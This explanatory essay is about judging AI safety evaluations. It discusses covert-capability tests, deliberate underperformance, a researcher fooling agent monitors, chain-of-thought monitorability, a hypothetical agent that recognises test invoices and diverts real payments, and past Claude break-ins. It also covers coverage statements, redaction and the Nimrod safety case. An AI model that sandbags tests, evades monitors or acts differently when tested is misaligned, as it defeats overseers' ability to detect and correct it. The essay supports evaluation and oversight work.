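Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, as Mowshowitz notes on thezvi. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

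Anthropic's main evidence is that models perform badly in tests of the skills that concealment would require. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and acting selectively. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview had covered the similar skills of opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

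In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested for abilities they believe scheming requires. With this approach, evaluators don't have to catch a model scheming, because a model that lacks a necessary skill can't scheme effectively, whatever its goals.

### Is the argument circular?

A model with strong covert skills could fail these tests on purpose, so treating poor results as evidence for Claim 1 comes close to assuming that Claim 1 is true. Reviewers raised the same objection to Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

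In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue that circular arguments, like arguments from ignorance, can be strong or weak depending on their content. This argument becomes stronger with evidence that would be harder for a deceptive model to fake.

One source of evidence is how earlier models scored on the same tests. If covert skills develop gradually, some earlier generation should have been skilled enough for a test to detect but not skilled enough to hide it. Low scores across several generations are therefore better evidence of safety than a low score from the latest model alone. This argument fails if the skills appear suddenly, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation.

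Other companies' models are a second source of evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. It would be a considerable coincidence if models from several companies were all hiding the same skill. But the companies use overlapping training data and similar methods, so their models aren't fully independent.

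Real incidents provide a third source of evidence, because nobody was testing the models for concealment at the time. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. In recent incidents they left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs. This is useful evidence, but it comes only from incidents that people discovered, so it can't show that AI systems always conceal misbehaviour badly.

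METR also had a researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). Acting in place of a model, the researcher defeated existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This is reassuring, especially because the researcher was trying to find weaknesses. But the conclusion assumes that a model would have to do its planning where the monitors could read it, so it supports Claim 1 less than it might seem to. Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of the Risk Report did not test the claim again.

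Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he doubts the value of Anthropic's particular evidence and expects the claim to become less true over time. He also points out that Anthropic failed to notice Claude's break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old transcripts. Those models weren't hiding anything. Their actions were in the records, but nobody had looked. The detection probability is really a product:

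$$d = s \times r$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a misaligned model leaves signs, and $r$ is the chance that someone looks at them and recognises what they mean. Claim 1 supports a high $s$. If $s$ is 95% and $r$ is 30%, the detection probability is still under 29%.

The incidents increased Anthropic's uncertainty about the risk. They also made its earlier clean results weaker evidence of safety, because the searches behind those results now looked more likely to have missed something.

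### How long the premise can last

Even if Claim 1 is true of the models in the August report, it may not be true of their successors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined models' ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability could make written reasoning less useful to monitors. Models that are better at predicting text tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote.

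OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, but it expects that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. UK AISI reached a similar view after testing models before release.

Anthropic's ability tests are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 (an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5) than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in ability. Evidence for a premise like Claim 1 is therefore getting harder to collect.

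### Two agents that give the same answers

Some disagreements about a clean result would remain however many more tests of the same kind were run. Black-box tests examine only what goes into a system and what comes out. Imagine that the invoice company has two agents. The first is honest. The second contains an exact copy of the first, plus a part that recognises the company's test invoices and sends them to the copy. The second agent diverts the payment on all invoices that it doesn't send to the copy.

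Both agents give identical answers to every test, so a clean result is equally likely from either, however many test invoices the company uses. The result therefore provides no evidence about which agent the company has. An alarming result can have the same problem. A model that knew only the memorised answers to a biology exam would pass the exam but couldn't help anyone with any other question.

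These examples are deliberately unrealistic. But the second agent passes every test, so anyone who dismisses it needs a reason from outside the tests, which might be a theory about what training tends to produce or evidence from inside the model. People with different theories can therefore draw different conclusions from the same test results. The second agent is also less far-fetched than it used to be, because models can now often tell a test transcript from a real one.

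### When the answer depends on the prior

People can agree completely about a test and still disagree about the risk that remains. Bayes' rule has a second form that makes this clear. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

$$\text{odds after a clean result} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It depends on the test and not on anyone's prior. When $f$ is zero and $d$ is 0.9, the ratio is one tenth, so everyone divides their odds by ten:

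| Prior | After a clean result with $d = 0.3$ | After a clean result with $d = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9.1% |

Someone who starts at 50% and sees a clean result from the better test ends up about as worried as someone who starts at 10% and sees no test.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that estimates of scheming would probably still depend heavily on the prior. He was considering future AI systems that outperform top human experts, and a demanding standard that would keep a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe below about 0.25%. He considered scheming reasonably likely before seeing any test results.

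Greenblatt then imagined that all the evidence turned out well, including the design of the AI, experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the AI's own behaviour. He gave this perhaps a 15% chance. Even then, he could imagine his estimate of the probability of scheming falling only to about 3%. To lower it to 0.25%, a company would need further evidence that cut the odds by a factor of about 13. If that evidence were a single clean result from a test with no false alarms, the test would need about a 92% chance of detecting scheming by an AI system that is trying not to be caught.

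The extra factor could also come from control, meaning protections that would prevent harm even if the AI system were scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction from control would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive. For a fourfold reduction, he put the chance at about 25%.

These numbers are one person's guesses about systems that didn't exist, and a reader could reasonably choose others. Someone who reached 1% instead of 3% would need a further factor of only about four. Greenblatt's main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An AI system may have a high chance of being safe even if nobody can find evidence that would make them very confident of it. He points out that an 80% chance of safety may be much easier to achieve than strong confidence in 80% of the cases where the system could be safe.

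### Why weak evidence still counts

None of these objections shows that clean results are worthless in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, argues that in probability theory absence of evidence is always evidence of absence. Let $H$ be the danger and $E$ a sign of it. The prior is then a weighted average of the two possible conclusions:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{no } E)\,P(H \mid \text{no } E)$$

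If seeing a sign of danger would raise the probability of danger above the prior, not seeing it must lower that probability, because the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the prior. Yudkowsky adds that the effect may be strong or very weak, depending on how likely the danger was to produce the sign. Fossils form so rarely, for instance, that a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence.

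This is a good answer to anyone who uses the slogan to dismiss every clean result. If a failed audit would have raised a critic's estimate of the risk, then to be consistent the critic must lower it after a pass, even if only slightly.

Small reductions can also add up. Three clean results that each halve the odds would reduce a 10% risk to about 1.4%, as long as the methods don't tend to miss the same problems. Tests of ability, examinations of a model's internal activity and records of real use are less likely to do so than three sets of similar questions.

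Yudkowsky's argument establishes the direction of the change but not its size. Black-box tests can't distinguish the two invoice agents, because the second would never produce a warning sign in a test. In other cases the change is too small to matter. If the invoice company needs the risk to be below 1% before it can use its agent, a clean result that lowers the estimate from 10% to 7.2% isn't enough.

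Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's arguments. He assumed that the Risk Report contained the best arguments the company could find, and he had expected stronger ones. After reading it, he was modestly less confident that the risk was low. The absence of a strong argument is evidence that none exists if the company would probably have published one. This inference is weaker when a company redacts parts of its report, because a strong argument might depend on the redacted material.

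## How to write down the gaps

To judge how much a clean result should reassure them, readers need to know what the tests covered and how likely the tests were to find a danger. A coverage statement records what an evaluation tested, assumed and excluded, and what it could not have detected. It can fit on a page, and the evaluators already know most of what goes in it.

A general paragraph of limitations is a poor way to record gaps. Suppose the report on a biology trial includes this passage: "Our participants may not represent all attackers, laboratory conditions may differ from real ones, and future models may be more capable. Readers should interpret these results with caution." All of this would be true of almost any trial. A reader who is worried about trained biologists can't tell whether the caveat about participants slightly weakens the conclusion about trained biologists or removes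 all support for it.

A useful statement lists the conclusions each gap affects, because the same gap can invalidate one conclusion and barely change another. For example, if evaluators tested a model only in English, their estimate of its chemistry knowledge is probably still sound, but their claim that it refuses dangerous requests may be badly wrong for people who write in Yoruba.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave each main limitation its own heading, such as "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Separate headings are much better than a general paragraph because readers can trace which conclusions each limitation affects. This one directly affects Claim 3.4, where Anthropic relies on its alignment assessment, but has hardly any bearing on how well the company guards its model weights.

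A conclusion can also be right when the published evidence for it is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of catastrophe as very low. METR agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

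### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score), and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on trials with people. It concerns only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test well.

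The checklist has 28 questions in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

| Group | Examples of what the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, a sample question and answer, and the results that would rule a capability in or out |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method and how far graders agreed |
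| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the test, or why a comparison with people would not make sense |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would falsify it and any notable disagreements about it |

STREAM has a minimum level of detail and a fuller one, so a grader can give a report partial credit.

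The item about ruling out capabilities is the most useful for finding gaps. It requires the developer to state which scores, if any, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. This depends on how hard the test is. A model that fails a test most professional biologists also fail might still know enough to help a beginner. If the developer states that no score on the test would rule out the capability, readers know not to be reassured by a low score.

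The developer also reports what would falsify its overall conclusion and whether it registered those conditions in advance. Without advance registration, it could see the score first and then choose a threshold just above it.

Small details of a test can change what a score means. For its model o3, OpenAI took a published test of laboratory protocols and replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions, which made the test harder and more realistic. Someone who compared o3's score with scores on the original test would underestimate the model. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't understand the changes without good documentation.

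STREAM's main weakness as a record of gaps is that it documents each test separately. A developer could answer every question about three benchmarks and never mention a threat that none of them covers. The checklist includes the uncertainty of each score but not the smallest effect the test could have detected, although a reader who knows some statistics could often estimate that effect from the uncertainty.

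### Advice from Anthropic and from governments

STREAM is for tests of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which Anthropic defines as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Such an evaluation measures whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

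The two kinds of test therefore need different coverage statements. After a capability test, evaluators have to explain why a model that failed the test couldn't do the dangerous work. After a propensity test, they have to explain why the requests they tried resemble the ones the model will get. If they tested neither the old model nor the new one in Yoruba, the claim that the new model is "safer than its predecessor" applies only to the languages they did test.

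Governments have begun to give similar advice to outside evaluators. NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state the scope and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". If they adjust a test over several rounds, they should record what they changed, why, and how the results differed.

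The guidance lists its own exclusions fairly well. It covers only automated tests of models, and refers readers to other documents for tests of agents and trials with people. It excludes propensity tests without referring readers to another document on them. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it will declare their exclusions without advice on how those exclusions affect their conclusions.

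### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models send a report on each one to the EU's AI Office. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also document their evaluations and their assumptions about how people will use the model. As NAAIMES notes, the Code requires evaluations to be internally valid (right about the test conditions), externally valid (informative about real conditions) and reproducible. The public may get only a summary, from which developers can remove material that is commercially sensitive or whose publication would weaken their protections.

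California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore comply without assessing smaller harms.

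The EU Code is strongest on when a conclusion expires, SB 53 on explaining redactions, and STREAM on whether a score could rule out an ability. None of them requires a developer to list the threats it left untested and the conclusion each one affects, or to state beside its conclusion the smallest danger its tests would probably have detected. A member of the public could therefore read that a trial found "no significant uplift" without learning that the trial would probably have missed a doubling.

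### A worked coverage statement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chat model helps novices with dangerous biology. It recruits 400 people with no laboratory training and gives them harmless stand-in tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. After four weeks, 44 of the 200 people with the model have finished the tasks (22%), against 40 of the 200 without it (20%). The developer might write:

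| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim supported | Four weeks' access to version 3 probably did not raise novices' success at our stand-in tasks by more than 10 percentage points. |
| Threat tested | A novice working alone uses the model's advice for laboratory work towards a known biological agent. |
| Exclusion: obtaining materials | We could not test this safely and have no estimate. We make no claim about whether a novice could complete an attack. |
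| Exclusion: trained biologists | Our *Expert Trial*, version 2, May 2026, covers them. The claim above does not apply to them. |
| Exclusion: other languages | Testing five more would have cost $300,000. The model may help more where the internet offers less, so the claim applies only to English. |
| Attacker assumed | One person with four weeks, no expert help and no means of retraining the model. We switched off refusals, so the result is not evidence that our safeguards work. |
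| Configuration | Version 3 with web search and text only. The released product also accepts photographs, which could make its advice more useful. The claim does not yet extend to that feature. |
| Smallest detectable effect | We had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 32%, and would probably have missed a rise to 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points worse with the model to 10 points better. |
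| Evidence withheld | The task list and 12 transcripts of the model's most useful advice, because they could help an attacker. The transcripts make us slightly less confident in the claim. Two outside biologists, named below, read everything and agreed. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model or its tools, or if someone publishes a way to get much better advice from it. |

The claim in the first row has to be far narrower than "our model does not help novices make biological weapons", because the other rows are incompatible with that broader claim. At the top of the confidence interval, the model would help an extra 100 of every 1,000 novices finish the tasks.

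The statement also shows readers what a better evaluation would require. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each group, more than five times as many as it had. The gap on photographs is probably easier to close, because a modest trial could show whether they make a large difference.

The row on withheld evidence shows whether that evidence supports the claim or counts against it. Writing only "We have withheld 12 transcripts for security reasons" would be just as secure, but readers would have to guess which is true.

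### Evidence that readers can't see

Withheld evidence forces the reader to trust the evaluators' judgement. How much the reader loses varies, as METR's statements about redactions in its own work show:

- After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions or tone.
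- In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.
- In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that most of its key evidence was missing.

METR could make the last disclosure because it had secured the right to report whether Anthropic used its power to redact, and whether any findings depended heavily on what was removed. Every outside evaluator should ask for this right. Using it reveals no secrets, and without it readers might have trusted the three reports equally.

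The November assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the public evidence, a benchmark index, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The hidden evidence might have helped readers choose within that range, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Withholding evidence is a greater loss to readers when the evidence is ambiguous, because two competent evaluators might draw different conclusions from it.

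*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one of the redacted parts was METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers therefore know more about how fast Anthropic has been moving than about whether it can keep speeding up.

A description of the evaluators' access helps readers decide how much to trust them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. This access makes the main estimate worth taking seriously, but a small team could still have missed a problem that no interviewee mentioned and no dataset recorded.

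A report with no redactions can still depend on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, none of which the public could examine. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A coverage statement should therefore list any evidence that a report relies on but doesn't include, whether or not it appeared in a draft.

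Summaries of hidden evidence can mislead without being false. Anthropic's public report in August described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because a reader of the public sentence could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic could have published the central estimate and its doubts about it without revealing the underlying data.

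### The case for open evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She says AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and she wants investigators to produce more concrete evidence before anyone talks about auditing. Outsiders would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the hard scientific questions.

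Cotra expects three benefits from openness. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She concedes that complete openness is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies need to protect intellectual property. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

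Anthropic's main reasons for secrecy are preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, the same reasons it gave for redacting the Opus 4.6 report. It gives independent evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, instead of publishing everything itself. Anthropic also redacts material in its Frontier Safety Roadmap from which attackers could learn too much about its current protections. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text.

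After METR's November assessment appeared with redactions, a House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing material was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He recognised the case against publication but argued that it didn't rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

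Byrne has the stronger argument. White's reason is serious, especially for people who fear a race between developers, because publishing research secrets could speed up that race. But it only justifies keeping the material from competitors. Sharing the report with a committee that keeps it confidential would not speed up any developer. The remaining objection is the risk of a leak, which White's letter doesn't argue. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, but thinks the US Congress should see the full version and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

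Private disclosure would achieve only part of what Cotra wants. With expert help, the committee could check whether METR's conclusions follow from its evidence, but outside scientists and other companies would learn nothing new. Her first benefit also conflicts with the reason for the redactions, because competitors who can study a company's practices in detail may learn how to build more capable models as well as safer ones. Companies could reduce this conflict by separating information about safety from information about capabilities. Details of how a company monitors its agents, and how often the monitoring fails, would probably help a competitor's safety team much more than its training team.

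### Attackers, training to the test and the two-tier remedy

Publishing gaps can also help attackers, but on balance the company with the invoice agent should still disclose that it has not tested invoices in Polish. Thieves would learn what to try first, but not whether it would work, since the agent may handle Polish well. They could also discover any weakness by sending a few invoices, whereas the company's suppliers have no comparable way of finding out.

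If the company knows of a weakness, such as a hidden instruction that the agent still follows, it should fix the weakness before describing it publicly. Until then, it can publish how the weakness affects its conclusion ("we do not claim that the agent resists hidden instructions") and share the details privately with someone who can check them.

Detailed reports can also spoil future tests. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then no longer measure ability on unfamiliar problems. NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or the answers private. A developer might also fix only the faults that a report lists, and not similar ones. A coverage statement needs the categories tested and the numbers behind the result, which evaluators can give without revealing the questions. STREAM includes one sample question with its answer, but evaluators can use a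 retired one.

The usual remedy is to give a regulator or another trusted body more detail than the public gets. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Similarly, under the EU Code the AI Office gets a full report and everyone else gets at most a summary. In the worked example, the public would get the whole table, and the institute would also get the task list and the 12 transcripts.

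A third party's statement is most useful when it covers whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. For example, "We have read all 12 transcripts, and they do not change our view that the model gave novices little help with these tasks" lets readers rely on a second judgement about a specific claim, whereas "We have seen the transcripts" adds little.

Sharing secrets gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, someone stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. There is still a case for sharing secrets,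 but these attacks are a reason to give them to a few well-protected bodies instead of many.

The remedy also depends on developers cooperating where the law doesn't require them to. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A voluntary arrangement may fail just when a developer has most to hide, so duties to disclose to a regulator are probably more useful than promises to do so.

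A duty to disclose the risks they find could discourage developers from looking for them. METR raised this worry in a 2025 note on what companies should share, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. The danger is greatest when a developer has to report only its findings, because it then has nothing to report about a threat it never tested. A coverage statement removes some of the advantage of not testing, because the developer has to list the untested threat as an exclusion, give a reason, and give up any conclusion that depends on having tested it.

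## How decision-makers should weigh an evaluation with exclusions

A coverage statement lists an evaluation's gaps, but decision-makers still have to choose how to respond to them. The loss of a British military aircraft shows that people can record a fatal hazard in a safety case and still do nothing effective about it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

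The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

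The Ministry accepted the work anyway. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team later rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

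The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weaker evidence of its safety than many of the people involved assumed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so for roughly half of those years there was no experience of it. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

The Nimrod case only partly supports the idea that recording a gap does nothing unless someone has to act on it. The project team did act on the open hazards, but it closed the most important one on inadequate grounds. A duty to act would have helped only if the people with that duty had read the evidence and been required to have good evidence of their own before closing a hazard.

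Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", because the old name encouraged people to assume safety. He wanted them to be short, with a major role for the crews who flew and maintained the aircraft. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at York, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where work remains. In 2010 the Ministry set up a single regulator for military aviation.

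The UK Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, requires each programme to keep a hazard log that shows what decisions people took, when and why, and to keep it up to date for as long as the system exists. An AI developer could do the same with its exclusions. Each exclusion would need a named owner, a deadline and a default, such as "if we have not tested photographed invoices by 1 March, the agent stops accepting them". Without a default, a hazard can stay open indefinitely while the system stays in use.

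### Six ways to respond to an exclusion

Someone deciding whether to approve a system, such as the invoice company's agent, has at least six possible responses to a threat the evaluation excluded. The best one depends on how severe the harm could be, whether people could reverse it, and what problems a delay would cause.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the earlier estimate | The harm is moderate and similar systems have a good record | Use the company's past losses to hijacked supplier accounts |
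| Assume the worst | Even the worst case is tolerable | Assume every hijacked account leads to a theft, but cap payments at $500 |
| Demand separate evidence | The harm is severe, a test is feasible and delay is cheap | Send the agent fake invoices from a hijacked account |
| Approve only the tested configuration | The threat depends on a feature that the company can turn off | Accept typed invoices but not photographs |
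| Approve with monitoring and a trigger | The harm starts small, shows early and is reversible | Suspend the agent if two suppliers report missing payments |
| Refuse | The harm is severe and irreversible, and nothing else lowers the risk enough | Keep the agent away from the staff pension fund |

An evaluation that excluded a threat usually provides no information about it, so decision-makers should leave their estimate of that risk unchanged, even if the results on other threats were clean. But the estimate has to be for this system. The company's past losses come from years when employees read every invoice, and employees may read less carefully now that an agent screens the invoices first.

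Assuming the worst is a quick way to dismiss exclusions that don't matter. If a company could afford the loss from the largest possible theft, it doesn't need to find out how likely that theft is. But assuming the worst as a general policy would block almost everything, because the worst case for most excluded threats is very bad.

Approval with monitoring requires somebody to notice the harm before it becomes serious and to have the power to stop it. A developer that has published a model's weights lacks that power. Monitoring also requires a specific trigger for intervening, which developers rarely publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM standard and found seven criteria that none of the reports met, including a concrete statement of what would falsify the developer's conclusion about its model's abilities.

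Experience after release can be very informative. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. A decision-maker who relies on this kind of evidence is using the release as a test, which is reasonable only if a bad result would be survivable.

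Refusal can be excessive even after a disaster. The coroner who investigated the Nimrod deaths recommended grounding the fleet until the Ministry had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule requires people to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit justifies, but it doesn't require them to eliminate it.

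### A break-even figure for the excluded threat

Decision-makers can often choose between these responses without an exact estimate of the excluded risk. Suppose the invoice company will tolerate a chance of 10 in 10,000 per year that thieves use the agent to bankrupt it. Its evaluators put the chance from the threats they tested at 2 in 10,000, but excluded hijacked supplier accounts. The company should approve the agent only if:

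$$R_{\text{excluded}} < R_{\text{tolerable}} - R_{\text{assessed}} = 10 - 2 = 8 \text{ in } 10{,}000$$

The managers need to resolve a disagreement about the size of the excluded risk only if one of them puts it above 8 in 10,000. A manager who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 and another who thinks it is 6 in 10,000 should both approve.

They can then look for the part of the estimate that the decision depends on. Suppose they agree that there is a 4% chance a year that a gang hijacks a supplier's account and attempts a theft of this size, and a 10% chance that the attempt gets past both the agent and the employee. Together, these give a chance of 40 in 10,000 a year. The last defence is the bank, which phones suppliers before it accepts new account details. To bring the chance below 8 in 10,000, the bank's calls have to stop more than 80% of the thefts that reach it.

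The managers have narrowed their disagreement about whether the agent was safe to a question about phone calls that they can test. With the bank's consent, they could submit fake changes of account details and count how many get through. If the calls stopped only 80% of fakes, the chance of stopping 14 out of 14 would be $0.8^{14}$, or about 4%. Stopping all 14 would therefore be good evidence that the calls stop more than 80%, provided the fakes were as convincing as a gang's.

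The margin of 8 in 10,000 has to cover all the exclusions combined. Three excluded threats at 3 in 10,000 each would add up to 9, so the company should refuse even though each one would fit within the margin alone. The assessed risk is also uncertain. If it could plausibly be 7 in 10,000 instead of 2, a cautious company would treat the margin as 3.

### When to pay for another test

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the agent saves the company $50,000 a year and bankruptcy would cost its owners $50 million. The owners break even when the chance of bankruptcy is $50,000 ÷ $50 million, or 10 in 10,000, so that is their limit.

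The managers think there is a 75% chance that the excluded risk is 3 in 10,000 and a 25% chance that it is 15. The average is 6, so without further evidence they should approve. But if the figure is really 15, the total risk is 17 in 10,000 and the expected loss is $85,000 a year, which is $35,000 more than the agent saves. A perfect test would let them avoid this outcome, so it is worth up to:

$$0.25 \times \$35{,}000 = \$8{,}750$$

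A test is worth less if it could give the wrong answer or if it delays the savings. If the two possible figures were 3 and 6, even a perfect test would be worth nothing, because the managers would approve the agent either way. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a good reason to demand more testing.

This calculation suits a company whose owners bear the loss. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no say in the release, so a developer's own profits are a poor basis for setting the limit. In practice, developers do much of the deciding. According to a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed, based on factors such as how people will use the model.

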